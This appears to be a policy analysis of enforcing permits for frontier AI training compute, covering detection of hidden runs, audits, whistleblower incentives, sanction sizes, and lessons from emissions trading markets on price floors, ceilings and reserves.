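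In small-scale training, that concealment also took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. If this held for large runs, hiding a run would cost more than many permits. If half of the $1.5bn that A spends on a run goes on compute, using 93 per cent more would cost it almost $700m, about twice the price of a $350m permit, whether or not the regulator caught it. However, Kimpson and colleagues used artificial power data instead of measurements from a real data centre, so it is too early to use the 87 per cent figure in the sanction formula. Meters also cover only the data centres where the regulator has installed them.

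To find the others, Baker and colleagues suggest inspections, information from suppliers, satellite images and financial audits. Sales records give a simple first test. If manufacturers have sold a million advanced chips in a country and owners can account for only 960,000, the missing 40,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. Some of the missing chips will be broken or in storage, but the regulator knows to ask about them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* concludes that cloud companies can probably detect work that a customer has arranged to avoid regulation.

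These methods suit runs on thousands of chips over several months, the scale that Baker and colleagues consider. Training spread over many locations may be harder to detect, so Harack and colleagues assume that verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If the regulator also keeps lowering its threshold as algorithms improve, covered runs may eventually need only a few hundred chips, and the estimated chance of detection should fall as the threshold does.

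### What an outside auditor can confirm

Third-party auditors could check how a company uses its chips, but current audits provide limited protection against deliberate deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four levels of assurance. Auditors rely less on information from the company as the levels rise, and at the highest level they could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The top two levels are not yet feasible. For the most advanced developers, the paper recommends the second-lowest level as a near-term goal, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements than at the lowest level.

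An auditor with access to compute records and staff could confirm that a declared run used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or find a careless mistake, but would have a harder time finding a run that managers had left out of the records. A regulator should therefore assume that audits are less likely to catch deliberate cheating than honest errors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be financially independent and to have their own oversight body, which matters here because a developer would pay a lot for a lenient auditor.

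If records have a 15 per cent chance of revealing a hidden run, staff reports 10 per cent and inspections 8 per cent, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.92, or just under 30 per cent. The true probability is lower, because a developer that keeps a whole data centre secret would probably escape both the records and the inspections.

### Staff who report their employer

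A frontier training run needs many employees, and some may object to breaking the law. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be ready sooner than new monitoring hardware, because they don't depend on new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 50 people know that a run has no permit and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 39 per cent. If only 20 know, it is 18 per cent. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but colleagues influence each other, so the real figures could be quite different.

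*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four-fifths of these insiders were executives or mid-level employees. At least 87 per cent seemed to have moral reasons, often combined with others. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and reporting the wrongdoing damaged the careers of about half.

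A regulator can't use these cases to estimate how likely employees are to report, because Beri and Baker drew them from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded. The sample leaves out employees who stayed silent or whom nobody believed. The cases are better evidence of what discourages people from reporting. Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were each present in at least 40 per cent of cases, and a regulator can address both. Beri and Baker recommend legal protection against retaliation, anonymous reporting and enough staff to handle the reports.

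They also recommend rewarding whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. For a $1.17bn fine, that would be about $117m to $350m, which might persuade even a highly paid AI researcher to risk a career. The reward has to be smaller than the fine, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation together and share the profit. A percentage is also worth little if the company can't pay, so for small developers the regulator might have to guarantee a minimum reward from its own budget.

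Timing is a more serious problem for AI. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Continuing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. A training run can finish in four months. A report after ten months could still lead to a fine and the deletion of the model, but in the meantime the company might have used the model and somebody might have stolen a copy.

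### Long gaps between audits

A developer that hasn't seen an inspector for two years may conclude that the regulator can't do its job. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models this with an inspector that either has very little capacity, and so rarely audits, or can choose how hard to try. The company doesn't know which kind it faces, and each period without an audit makes it more confident that the inspector is weak. Under certain conditions, after a long enough gap, every company willing to cheat does so, even if the inspector is competent and trying as hard as it can.

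For example, suppose a weak regulator audits a developer in 10 per cent of quarters and a strong one in 40 per cent. The developer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the regulator is weak, so it expects a 34 per cent chance of an audit each quarter. Each quarter without an audit multiplies the odds that the regulator is weak by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After eight such quarters, the developer is 87 per cent sure that the regulator is weak and expects only a 14 per cent chance of an audit. The regulator has not changed, but if every audit finds every violation, the sanction needed to deter the developer from skipping a $350m permit has risen from about $1.03bn to $2.5bn.

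Guaranteeing a minimum audit rate would help, as would telling developers about audits that found nothing, because an occasional clean audit helps restore the regulator's reputation. In a theoretical comparison of regulators with the same initial average audit rate, Lukyanov finds that a higher minimum rate keeps the expected chance of an audit higher after a long gap without one. When companies care a great deal about future profits, the gap that is certain to cause cheating can be very long.

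### Punishing honest developers by mistake

Large sanctions make mistakes expensive. Let e be the probability that the regulator wrongly punishes a developer that has obeyed the law. Obeying no longer guarantees safety, so what deters cheating is the difference between q and e, where q is still the probability that it punishes a developer that has cheated. The condition becomes

S ≥ p/(q − e)

Suppose the regulator accepts fairly weak evidence, so that q is 40 per cent and e is 5 per cent. A $350m permit then needs a sanction of $1,000m, and an honest developer loses $50m on average through mistakes. If the regulator demands stronger evidence, q might fall to 30 per cent and e to 1 per cent. The sanction rises to $1,207m, but the honest developer's average loss falls to $12m. Here the stricter standard of proof is better, as long as the guilty can pay the larger fine. Beri and Baker make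 the related point that false whistleblower reports do little harm to compliance unless they often succeed, in which case companies expect a fine whatever they do and have less reason to obey.

False alarms are a practical problem for automatic monitoring. If a regulator runs the power-meter test once a day at each of 100 data centres, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means about 37 false alarms a year. If hidden training takes place on one in every thousand site-days, slightly more than half of all alarms will be false. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other work with a rhythm like training's can set off the detector. An alarm should therefore lead to a request for records and then an inspection. The developer should have a chance to respond before any fine, as the AI Act requires for its own penalties.

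### Three emissions markets

Permit markets for pollution have tested different penalties over many years. In all three below, a company that lacks permits also has to make up the shortage, usually by giving up permits it would otherwise have used later. If the permit price stays at p and the cash penalty is F, cheating doesn't pay when

q ≥ p/(p + F)

A $2,000 penalty deters a company from operating without a $200 permit if the chance of detection is at least 9 per cent.

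The American sulphur dioxide programme, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain, has penalties of this size. The Clean Air Act (published by govinfo, the US government's document service) requires a power plant to pay $2,000 for each ton its permits don't cover, without waiting for the government to demand the money. The penalty rises with inflation and had reached $3,941 by 2018, according to *Acid Rain Excess Emissions Penalty Adjusted for 2018*, a guide from the training company Lion. The plant must also offset the excess emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *40 CFR Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2015) provides for deducting permits from its account.

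According to a 1995 notice on govinfo, every covered unit must install equipment that measures its emissions continuously. Detection is therefore close to certain. Permits usually cost less than $200 in the 1990s and peaked at about $1,600 in late 2005. Even at that peak, a 35 per cent chance of detection would have been enough to deter cheating, given the penalty of about $3,000.

EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) reports 100 per cent compliance in 2021, when sulphur dioxide emissions were 94 per cent below their 1990 level. According to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity*, every facility also held enough permits in 2022. These recent figures are weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because permits cost almost nothing by then. The nearly perfect compliance that Stranlund and Dhanda noted in the early American programmes is better evidence, because permits had a substantial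 price then.

The EU charges companies €100, adjusted for inflation since 2013, for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit without a permit. They must also surrender the missing permits, and the EU publishes their names. Companies responsible for about 99 per cent of covered emissions have typically surrendered enough permits. The penalty is smaller relative to permit prices than the American one was in the 1990s. When a permit costs €20, a 17 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. At €100, a price the market reached in early 2023, the chance has to be at least 50 per cent, before adjusting the penalty for inflation. Independent verifiers must check companies' emissions reports, which probably keeps the chance of detection above 50 per cent for most large plants.

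RECLAIM, a market for air pollution permits around Los Angeles, shows what can happen when prices jump. During California's electricity crisis in 2000, gas-fired power stations had to run much more. Many had put off installing pollution controls while permits were cheap. The price of a permit to emit a ton of nitrogen oxides rose from about $4,000 in 1999 to around $40,000 in 2000, and emissions exceeded the permits available for the year. In 2001 the regulator removed the large power producers from the market and charged them $15,000 for each ton they couldn't cover with permits.

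When a company exceeded its limit under RECLAIM, the regulator deducted the excess from its permits for a later year and could also seek civil penalties. A deduction is a weak deterrent during a temporary shortage. If permits cost $40,000 a ton this year and the company expects them to cost $15,000 next year, it saves $25,000 a ton by exceeding its limit now, before any other penalty. The main difficulty was that companies needed far more permits than existed, and the regulator couldn't shut down power stations during a blackout. Detection was a smaller problem because large plants had to measure their emissions.

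A tenfold increase in the price of a $350m compute permit would raise the necessary sanction from $1.17bn to $11.7bn. Few companies could pay that, and a government might hesitate to bankrupt a developer by imposing it. A compute regulator might find it easier to insist on its cap than RECLAIM's regulator did, because developers can postpone a training run more easily than a city can do without electricity. That could change if the government believed a delay would let another country overtake it.

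In other ways, compute is harder to regulate. A power station stays in one place, and the regulator knows it exists before it burns any fuel. The American compliance rate is the share of known facilities with enough permits. A similar rate for compute could be 100 per cent even if a developer were training in a data centre the regulator didn't know about.

The violations also differ in size. A power station short of permits for 50 tons pays a penalty for those 50 tons, which is small compared with its assets, while a developer without a permit for a training run pays a single fine that may exceed the value of everything it owns.

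## Combining an auction with price limits

An auction needs a larger sanction when the permit price is higher, and that price can double when demand doubles. A government can reduce this problem by limiting the price. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed a mixed system of this kind for pollution. Companies trade a fixed number of licences. The government pays them a set amount for each licence they leave unused, so nobody sells one for less. It also charges a set fee for each unit of pollution beyond a company's licences, so nobody pays more than that fee for a licence.

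A regulator can combine an auction of compute permits with price limits. It auctions a fixed number of permits, with a reserve price as the floor, and sells as many extra permits as developers want at a ceiling price. If demand pushes the price to the ceiling, the auction becomes a fixed-price sale.

### Three permits with a floor and a ceiling

In the six-developer example, suppose the regulator offers three permits with a price floor of $300m and a ceiling of $500m, and everyone obeys the law. At the original values, D's losing bid of $350m lies between the two limits, so A, B and C win and pay $350m each, as before.

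If all six values double, D would bid up to $700m in a plain auction. With the price limits, nobody needs to bid more than $500m, because anyone can buy at that price. A, B, C and D do, but E doesn't because its run is worth only $400m. If the values halve, the floor works like the $300m reserve price in the earlier auction, and only A and B buy.

| Demand | Plain auction of three | Posted price of $360m | Auction with both limits |
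|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3 runs at $350m | 3 runs | 3 runs at $350m |
| Values double | 3 runs at $700m | 5 runs | 4 runs at $500m |
| Values halve | 3 runs at $175m | 1 run | 2 runs at $300m |

With K permits on offer, the price is whichever of three numbers lies in the middle: the floor, the (K+1)th value and the ceiling.

Combining an auction with price limits can work better than either method alone when each additional run does more harm than the last. Suppose the first run does $200m of expected harm, the second $300m, and so on. The best number of runs is then three at the original values, four if the values double and two if they halve, as in the last column. After a doubling, the plain auction excludes D's run, which would have produced a net gain of $200m. The posted price allows E's run, whose expected harm exceeds its value by $200m.

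These harm figures suit the two limits perfectly, but a real regulator would have to guess them. Even so, the best mixed system can't be worse than the best pure one, because a mixed system becomes a plain auction when the floor is zero and nobody reaches the ceiling, and a fixed price when the floor and ceiling are equal. The ceiling should be close to the harm from an extra run. If a fourth run would do $1,200m of harm, a ceiling of $500m would let D train after the doubling, for a net loss of $500m.

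The price limits also allow for larger errors in estimating demand. The number of runs stays at three unless values fall by more than 40 per cent or rise by about 43 per cent. With the posted price of $420m considered earlier, a fall of just over 16 per cent or a rise of 20 per cent was enough to change it.

The ceiling also allows a single sanction to work at any level of demand. Nobody cheats if the expected penalty is at least the permit price, and the ceiling means no developer has to pay more than $500m. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, a sanction of about $1.67bn is enough. A plain auction would need $2.33bn if values doubled and $3.5bn if they tripled. A legislature can write the $1.67bn figure into law once, and the regulator can check in advance which developers could pay it. But this works only if the regulator sells permits at the ceiling price throughout the year. If it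 sold them only on auction day, a developer that decided to train in June might have to wait until December or cheat.

### Reserves that run out

Many permit markets have a weaker upper limit called a reserve, which is unrelated to a reserve price. The regulator sets aside a fixed number of extra permits and sells them only if the price reaches a trigger. Once those permits are sold, the price can rise further.

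For example, the regulator could hold one extra permit in reserve with a trigger of $500m. If values double, four developers pay $500m each, as they would under the ceiling. If values triple, E's run is worth $600m. Under the ceiling, E would buy a permit too, making five runs. With the reserve, only four permits exist, so E's losing bid raises the price to $600m and the sanction must be $2bn. If values quadruple, the price is $800m and the sanction $2.67bn. The reserve never allows more than four runs, but unlike the ceiling, it doesn't cap the price or the sanction.

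The states in RGGI, the carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States, introduced a reserve in 2013, and it sold out at the first auction in which it opened, when the price reached $4, according to JD Supra's *Sold-Out RGGI Auction Triggers Cost Containment Reserve (Which Sells Out, Too)*. It ran out again in 2025. By September, allowances cost $22.25, above the reserve's trigger price of $17.03, according to Potomac Economics' *Auction 69 Market Monitor Report* (2025).

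The RGGI states sold their entire 2026 reserve at one auction in March. It held about 7.8 million allowances, a tenth of the 78.5 million that RGGI's *2025 Annual Report* gives as the cap for 2026 before Virginia rejoined. According to RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026), 52 bidders sought 3.3 times the initial supply, which opened the reserve at $18.22. Even with the whole reserve sold, the price settled at $24.99. The monitor found no material evidence of collusion. The price rose to $35.00 in June, according to RGGI (2026), and to $37.65 in September, according to *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026).

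The reserve probably lowered the March price, since it added over 40 per cent to that auction's supply. But a power company that had counted on paying no more than $18.22 faced a price more than twice that by September.

In June the states said they would consider "targeted measures" to make allowances more affordable, according to Carbon Pulse's *RGGI Market* (2026). In *RGGI Is Running Out of Gas*, a critical account, Caiazza (2026) says they added about 3.5 million allowances from state accounts to the September auction and assigned another 2.2 million to the next one. Even so, futures prices had passed $47 by mid-November.

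From 2027, RGGI will have a cap that starts at 69.8 million allowances and two reserves of 11.7 million each, each with its own trigger price, according to Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2025). Together the reserves equal about a third of the cap, so they should last longer than the old reserve, but demand could still exhaust them.

RGGI also has a reserve for low prices, which let the states withhold up to 7.28 million allowances in 2026 if the price fell below $8.41. The absolute minimum price was $2.69. With prices above $24, neither rule affected the auctions described here.

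### California and the chance of reaching a limit

California's carbon market combines a price floor, a reserve of allowances and a price ceiling. It opened with only the floor and the reserve, and the state had not decided what to do if the reserve ran out. A 2017 law extended the market to 2030 and required a hard price ceiling. The California Air Resources Board's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025) lists two price steps below that ceiling, with 66.8 million allowances available at $65.31 and 89.5 million at $83.92.

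Prices in the 2026 auctions stayed below those upper limits. In February, allowances sold at the floor of $27.94, partly because the regulator was also offering allowances left unsold in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Energy Transition Highlights* (2026). The August price was $32.48, less than half the lowest reserve price, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California and Quebec release summary results from 48th joint cap-and-trade allowance auction*. The August auction was the first under rules the state completed in May. Environmental Defense Fund's *California’s latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage* (2026) suggests that the new rules raised confidence, but one auction is weak evidence of that.

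Prices at the floor were foreseeable. Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, estimated the chance of different prices using only information available before California's market opened. They fitted a statistical model to data from 1992 to 2010 on the main causes of emissions, such as economic output and driving, and used it to simulate 1,000 possible paths for emissions from 2013 to 2020. They combined each path with randomly drawn estimates of how much other policies, such as fuel-economy standards, would cut emissions and how strongly people would respond to the permit price. Then they counted how often the price ended in each range.

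| Where the price ends | Actual cap, 2013–2020 | Cap most likely to give a middle price | Extended market to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or near the floor | 95.1% | 50.0% | 46% |
| Between the limits | 0.9% | 8.1% | 20% |
| Within the reserve's price range | 2.9% | 26.5% | not separate |
| Above the reserve, or at a hard ceiling | 1.1% | 15.4% | 34% |

The first column partly reflects a generous cap, so Borenstein and colleagues repeated the calculation for 1,001 caps between 2,000 and 3,000 million tonnes. At every cap, the chance of a price between the floor and the reserve was below 10 per cent. The last column comes from a related analysis, which assumed a hard ceiling of $85 in 2030 and more time for people to respond to the price.

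Extreme prices are likely because emissions are hard to predict and respond only weakly to the permit price. On average estimates, raising the price from the floor to the top of the range would have cut emissions by about 35 million tonnes over eight years, while the forecast for 2015 emissions alone had a 90 per cent range of 316 to 390 million tonnes. Early results fit this analysis, as the price averaged only 67 cents above the floor in the 21 auctions to the end of 2017, and five of those auctions did not sell every allowance.

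Demand for compute permits may be even harder to forecast. In the six-developer example, the price stays between the limits only if D's value does, which requires values to fall by less than 14 per cent or rise by less than 43 per cent from their original levels. If purchases of AI chips more than double in a year, the price could well end up at the ceiling. The regulator should therefore choose a floor and a ceiling that it would be willing to charge for years.

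An auction with price limits also needs a rule for changing the limits. California's floor was $10.50 in 2013 and rises by 5 per cent a year plus inflation. At that rate, a $500m ceiling would be about $525m a year later, before inflation. If permit values were doubling every year, the ceiling would soon be low enough to admit every developer in the example, as an outdated posted price would.

### New Zealand's unsold permits

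New Zealand replaced its fixed-price option with auctions in 2021, setting a floor and a reserve. The upper limit caused problems at first because prices passed the planned NZ$50 trigger within a year. The June 2026 auction had a floor of NZ$71 and two reserves with much higher triggers of NZ$203 and NZ$254, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme Interim Auction Monitor Report* (2026).

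Demand has since fallen far below those triggers. All four auctions failed in 2023. In March 2024, companies bought 2.97 million of 3.53 million units at the floor price of NZ$64, according to BusinessDesk's *ETS auction partially clears and raises $190m*. *Luxon quietly borrows $1.4 billion more to hide climate failure* (2026), a statement by the opposition Green Party, says that only two of ten auctions under the current government had sold any units by May 2026, and puts the lost revenue at NZ$1.4bn. The June auction was the sixth failure in a row (Carbon News, 2026), and nobody bid in September either (Xpansiv, *September 2026 Auction Results*, 2026).

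Companies didn't bid because they could buy units from each other for much less. The market price was NZ$41.70 around the time of the December 2025 auction, according to interest.co.nz's *NZ ETS Carbon Auctions 2025* (2025). The Climate Change Commission's *NZ ETS unit limits and price control settings for 2027–2031* (2026) estimates that companies still held 17 to 42 million surplus units. It also links the low price to government decisions in late 2025 that weakened climate policy and made it less certain. Units had traded at NZ$50 to NZ$60 before the price fell in November 2025, and they dropped to the low NZ$30s in January 2026.

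A failed auction can still partly serve the purpose of a price floor by keeping units off the market. By not selling cheaply in 2025, the government reduced the estimated surplus by a further 6 million units. The Commission is concerned that the surplus could shrink too far. On its central estimate, the market could be short of about 5 million units in 2028, compared with annual demand of about 33 million. Prices could then rise quickly and push the government into an unplanned intervention. The reserve wouldn't help much until the price had almost tripled from the floor.

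For that reason, the Commission recommended a temporary reserve with a lower trigger if the next review of the rules was delayed from 2027 to 2028. In August 2026 the government instead announced that it would extend the existing floor and reserve settings to 2031 (New Zealand Government, *Stable settings to maintain ETS certainty*, 2026).

A compute regulator could prevent companies from buying saved permits below the price floor by making permits expire after a year. When values halve in the six-developer example, C would pay up to $250m for a permit. The regulator won't sell one below $300m, but if permits didn't expire, a company with one left over from last year might. If enough companies had saved permits, the floor would stop only the government's own sales. Even with expiring permits, the government can't rely on auction revenue in a year of low demand.

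### Does a ceiling abandon the cap?

A price ceiling with unlimited permits removes the cap on training runs when demand is highest. If values triple, five developers train instead of three, and any other developer with $500m could join them. This is especially bad if benefit and harm rise together, because the extra runs then happen when each run does the most harm.

Supporters of a ceiling can reply that a cap the regulator can't enforce fails at the same moment. Suppose the sanction is $1.67bn, the chance of detection is 30 per cent, and values double in an auction with no ceiling. The expected penalty is $500m, so A, B, C and D bid no more than that. The regulator draws lots for the three permits, and the loser trains in secret. Four runs take place, as they would with a $500m ceiling, but with the ceiling all four developers train openly.

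This reply depends on its assumption about enforcement. If a developer caught cheating also loses its model, the same sanction can deter cheating at permit prices up to about $714m. The plain auction's price of $700m is below that, so the cap of three runs would hold after the doubling. The ceiling would then allow a fourth run that the regulator could have prevented. Stopping a run before it finishes would strengthen the cap further. The choice therefore depends on the highest permit price that the regulator can enforce. A ceiling above that price invites cheating, while a ceiling below it makes sense only if the extra runs are worth more than the harm they do.

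Political pressure also weakens caps. Borenstein and colleagues point out that a permit market can still work when prices are very high or low, but such prices tend to make governments intervene. In Los Angeles, the regulator took large power producers out of the market when prices soared. A price ceiling at least settles the response before companies in trouble start lobbying for relief.

RGGI's experience suggests that governments may relax a cap without giving it up. The states added 5.7 million allowances across two auctions, about 7 per cent of the original 2026 cap, and the price kept rising afterwards. A price ceiling with unlimited sales could have released far more. If a fifth training run might be catastrophic, a small reserve followed by a firm limit is safer than an unlimited ceiling, provided the regulator can enforce the high prices that may follow. If each run adds a similar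 amount of harm, the extra runs matter less and the ceiling's fixed sanction is an advantage.

### Unlimited supply of a safer chip

The objection to unlimited supply is much weaker if the product sold without limit can't do the damage. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to slow AI development, includes a possible rule of this kind for consumer hardware. The plan mainly regulates specialised AI chips, but somebody could in principle train a model on huge numbers of linked phones and laptops. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan estimates that a frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world today, which is too many to gather in secret.

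That protection would weaken if the world produced many more devices. Under the plan, if output were heading for about twice its current level, governments might cap the number of ordinary chips and let companies trade permits for them. Manufacturers could still make as many chips as they wanted if they redesigned them to prevent AI training. Governments might instead use only the cap or only the redesign. At current growth rates, output would double by the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI sped up the economy.

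The redesigned chip would cap the permit price. If it added $20 to the cost of a laptop and worked just as well for customers, no manufacturer would pay more than $20 for a permit to use an ordinary chip. Manufacturers would meet high demand by making more laptops without adding to the supply of chips that could train AI. A developer that wants a frontier model has no such substitute, because the abilities it hopes to sell are often the ones that worry the regulator.

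The rule would work only if buyers couldn't undo the redesign. A chip that meets a legal definition may still be useful for training, like the modified Nvidia chips DeepSeek used. If someone found a way to restore the blocked functions after manufacturers had sold a billion redesigned phones, a cap on new chips would come too late. Linking the phones to train a model would still be difficult. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.
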